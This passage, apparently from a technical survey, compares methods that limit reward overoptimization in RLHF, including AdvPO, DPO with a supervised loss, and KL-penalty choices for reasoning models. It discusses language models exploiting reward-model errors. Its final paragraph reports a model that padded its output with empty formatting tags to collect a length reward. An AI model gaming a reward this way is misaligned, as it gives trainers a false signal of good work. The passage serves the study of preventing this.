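This becomes the mean as β approaches zero and the minimum as β goes to infinity. If the scores are Gaussian with mean m and variance s², it is exactly m − βs²/2. The paper uses the same β here as in the penalty on the language model, so λ needs no separate tuning, and a lighter KL penalty makes the reward estimate more pessimistic. But at the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, λ would be 50, whereas 0.5 worked best when they selected among many responses. The two settings are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to justify testing the formula before relying on it.

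### Optimising against a confidence set

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid the cost of an ensemble by considering only errors in the reward model's last layer. This layer multiplies a list of features e(x, y) by a vector of weights w. The true weights should lie close to the estimate ŵ in directions where the preference data contain many examples, and may be further away in others. The set of plausible weights is the ellipsoid

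(w − ŵ)ᵀ M (w − ŵ) ≤ b²

where M adds up the products eeᵀ over the training responses, plus a small constant on the diagonal.

If g is the policy's average feature vector minus that of a set of reference responses, the worst weights in the ellipsoid give

ŵ·g − b √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g )

The second term is again a support function, and it is large when the policy's responses have features that were rare in the preference data. The developer inverts M once, before training, so training doesn't require a search for the worst reward model. AdvPO subtracts this term and keeps the usual KL penalty.

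The uncertainty set is coupled because the same weight vector applies to all responses. Zhang and colleagues prove that this coupling is less pessimistic than penalising each response for its own uncertainty. The reference responses, which can be human-written answers, set the zero point for the reward, as in inverse reward design.

The AdvPO experiments used 7-billion-parameter models trained on summaries and on conversations. GPT-4 and human annotators compared the outputs. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses against other methods; the remaining comparisons were ties.

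| AdvPO against | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% to 20.0% | 75% to 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% to 25.0% | 55% to 39% |
| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 43.0% to 30.5% | 77% to 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |

The second row is the best test of pessimism, because both methods use the same reference responses. AdvPO still wins, but for summaries its lead falls from 57 percentage points to 16, so good reference summaries account for much of its advantage over PPO. The ellipsoid also does not cover errors in the features themselves. The theory behind it assumes an infinitely wide network. If two responses differ only in ways the features miss, every choice of last-layer weights gives them the same reward.

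### A supervised loss that acts as an adversary

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, let the adversary choose any reward function in a large class, at a price. The adversary minimises

η [ average reward of π − average reward of a baseline − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀) ] + L(r)

where L(r) measures how badly the reward function r predicts the annotators' choices, and η sets the adversary's strength. The adversary can easily lower the reward of responses that nobody compared, while contradicting the data is expensive.

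To make the problem cheap, Zhihan Liu and colleagues exchange the order of the maximum and the minimum. For each r, the best policy is then the familiar one proportional to π₀ exp(βr). Writing r in terms of this policy, as DPO does, turns L(r) into the DPO loss, and everything else becomes

−(η/β) × average of log π(y|x) over the baseline's responses

plus a constant. This is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline, which can consist of the responses that annotators preferred. The developer adds it to DPO and never has to compute an adversary.

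Suppose there are three possible responses, and the only comparison in the data favours the first over the second. DPO drives the probability of the second towards zero but does not determine how the first and third share the rest, so a bad third response might end up with half. Adding a supervised loss to DPO moves that probability to the first response. In tests on two series of Zephyr chat models, the combined method did consistently better than DPO alone on two standard chat benchmarks.

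The paper's error bound shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons and, like the bound for χPO, requires good coverage of only the comparison policy. Exchanging the maximum and the minimum requires a further condition, which holds if any mixture of two reward functions in the class is also in the class. Huang and colleagues object that large language models do not satisfy this condition. They prove that without it, DPO plus a supervised loss can fail on the same constructed example where DPO alone fails. The proof that the supervised loss acts as an adversary therefore does not apply to the models people train, though the loss may still help in practice.

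### Uncertain preferences and adversarial examples

More recent work considers the worst case for other parts of the process. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats only the annotators' choices as uncertain, on the grounds that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and responses but not disagreement between people. For one pair of responses, the expected loss is linear in the probability that annotators prefer the first. If that probability can vary within an interval, the worst case is at one end, so the inner problem again needs no search. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes training for the worst case over prompts, which gives more weight to prompts the model handles badly. This protects against a change in what users ask, but not against a reward model that overrates the answers.

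People's preferences may also be inconsistent with any reward function, for example if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) therefore drops the reward and treats training as a game between two policies in which the preference probabilities are uncertain. However, Huang and colleagues prove that with unrestricted preferences, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

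An adversary can also help improve the reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for responses that score higher than a good ordinary response but that a comparison of two reward models marks as highly uncertain. The researchers added about 1,000 of these to the training data as rejected responses, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded. The retrained model may still be vulnerable to other attacks, but retraining, unlike a penalty, corrects some of the errors that a language model could exploit.

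### Reasoning models without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty in 2025. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, left it out because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. It also replaced the reward model with a check of the final answer, to avoid reward hacking. A survey of replications, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists several other projects that removed the penalty and two that kept it, and reports good results in both groups.

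Direct comparisons give mixed results:

- In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a weight of 0.001 pulled a 7-billion-parameter model back to its reference in the second stage of training, and its scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving.
- In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty made little difference to a model with 1.7 billion parameters.
- In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned faster without the penalty but later got worse, and it did less well on general tests.
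- In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without the penalty easily collapsed, and a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.

These studies measure accuracy on problems with known answers, so they show how the penalty affects learning and forgetting, but not whether it protects against a bad reward model. Reward hacking can still occur when answers are checkable. In the visual-spatial study, the model began to leave out its reasoning, so the researchers added a reward for length. The model then sometimes earned that reward by writing extra formatting tags that contributed nothing to its reasoning.
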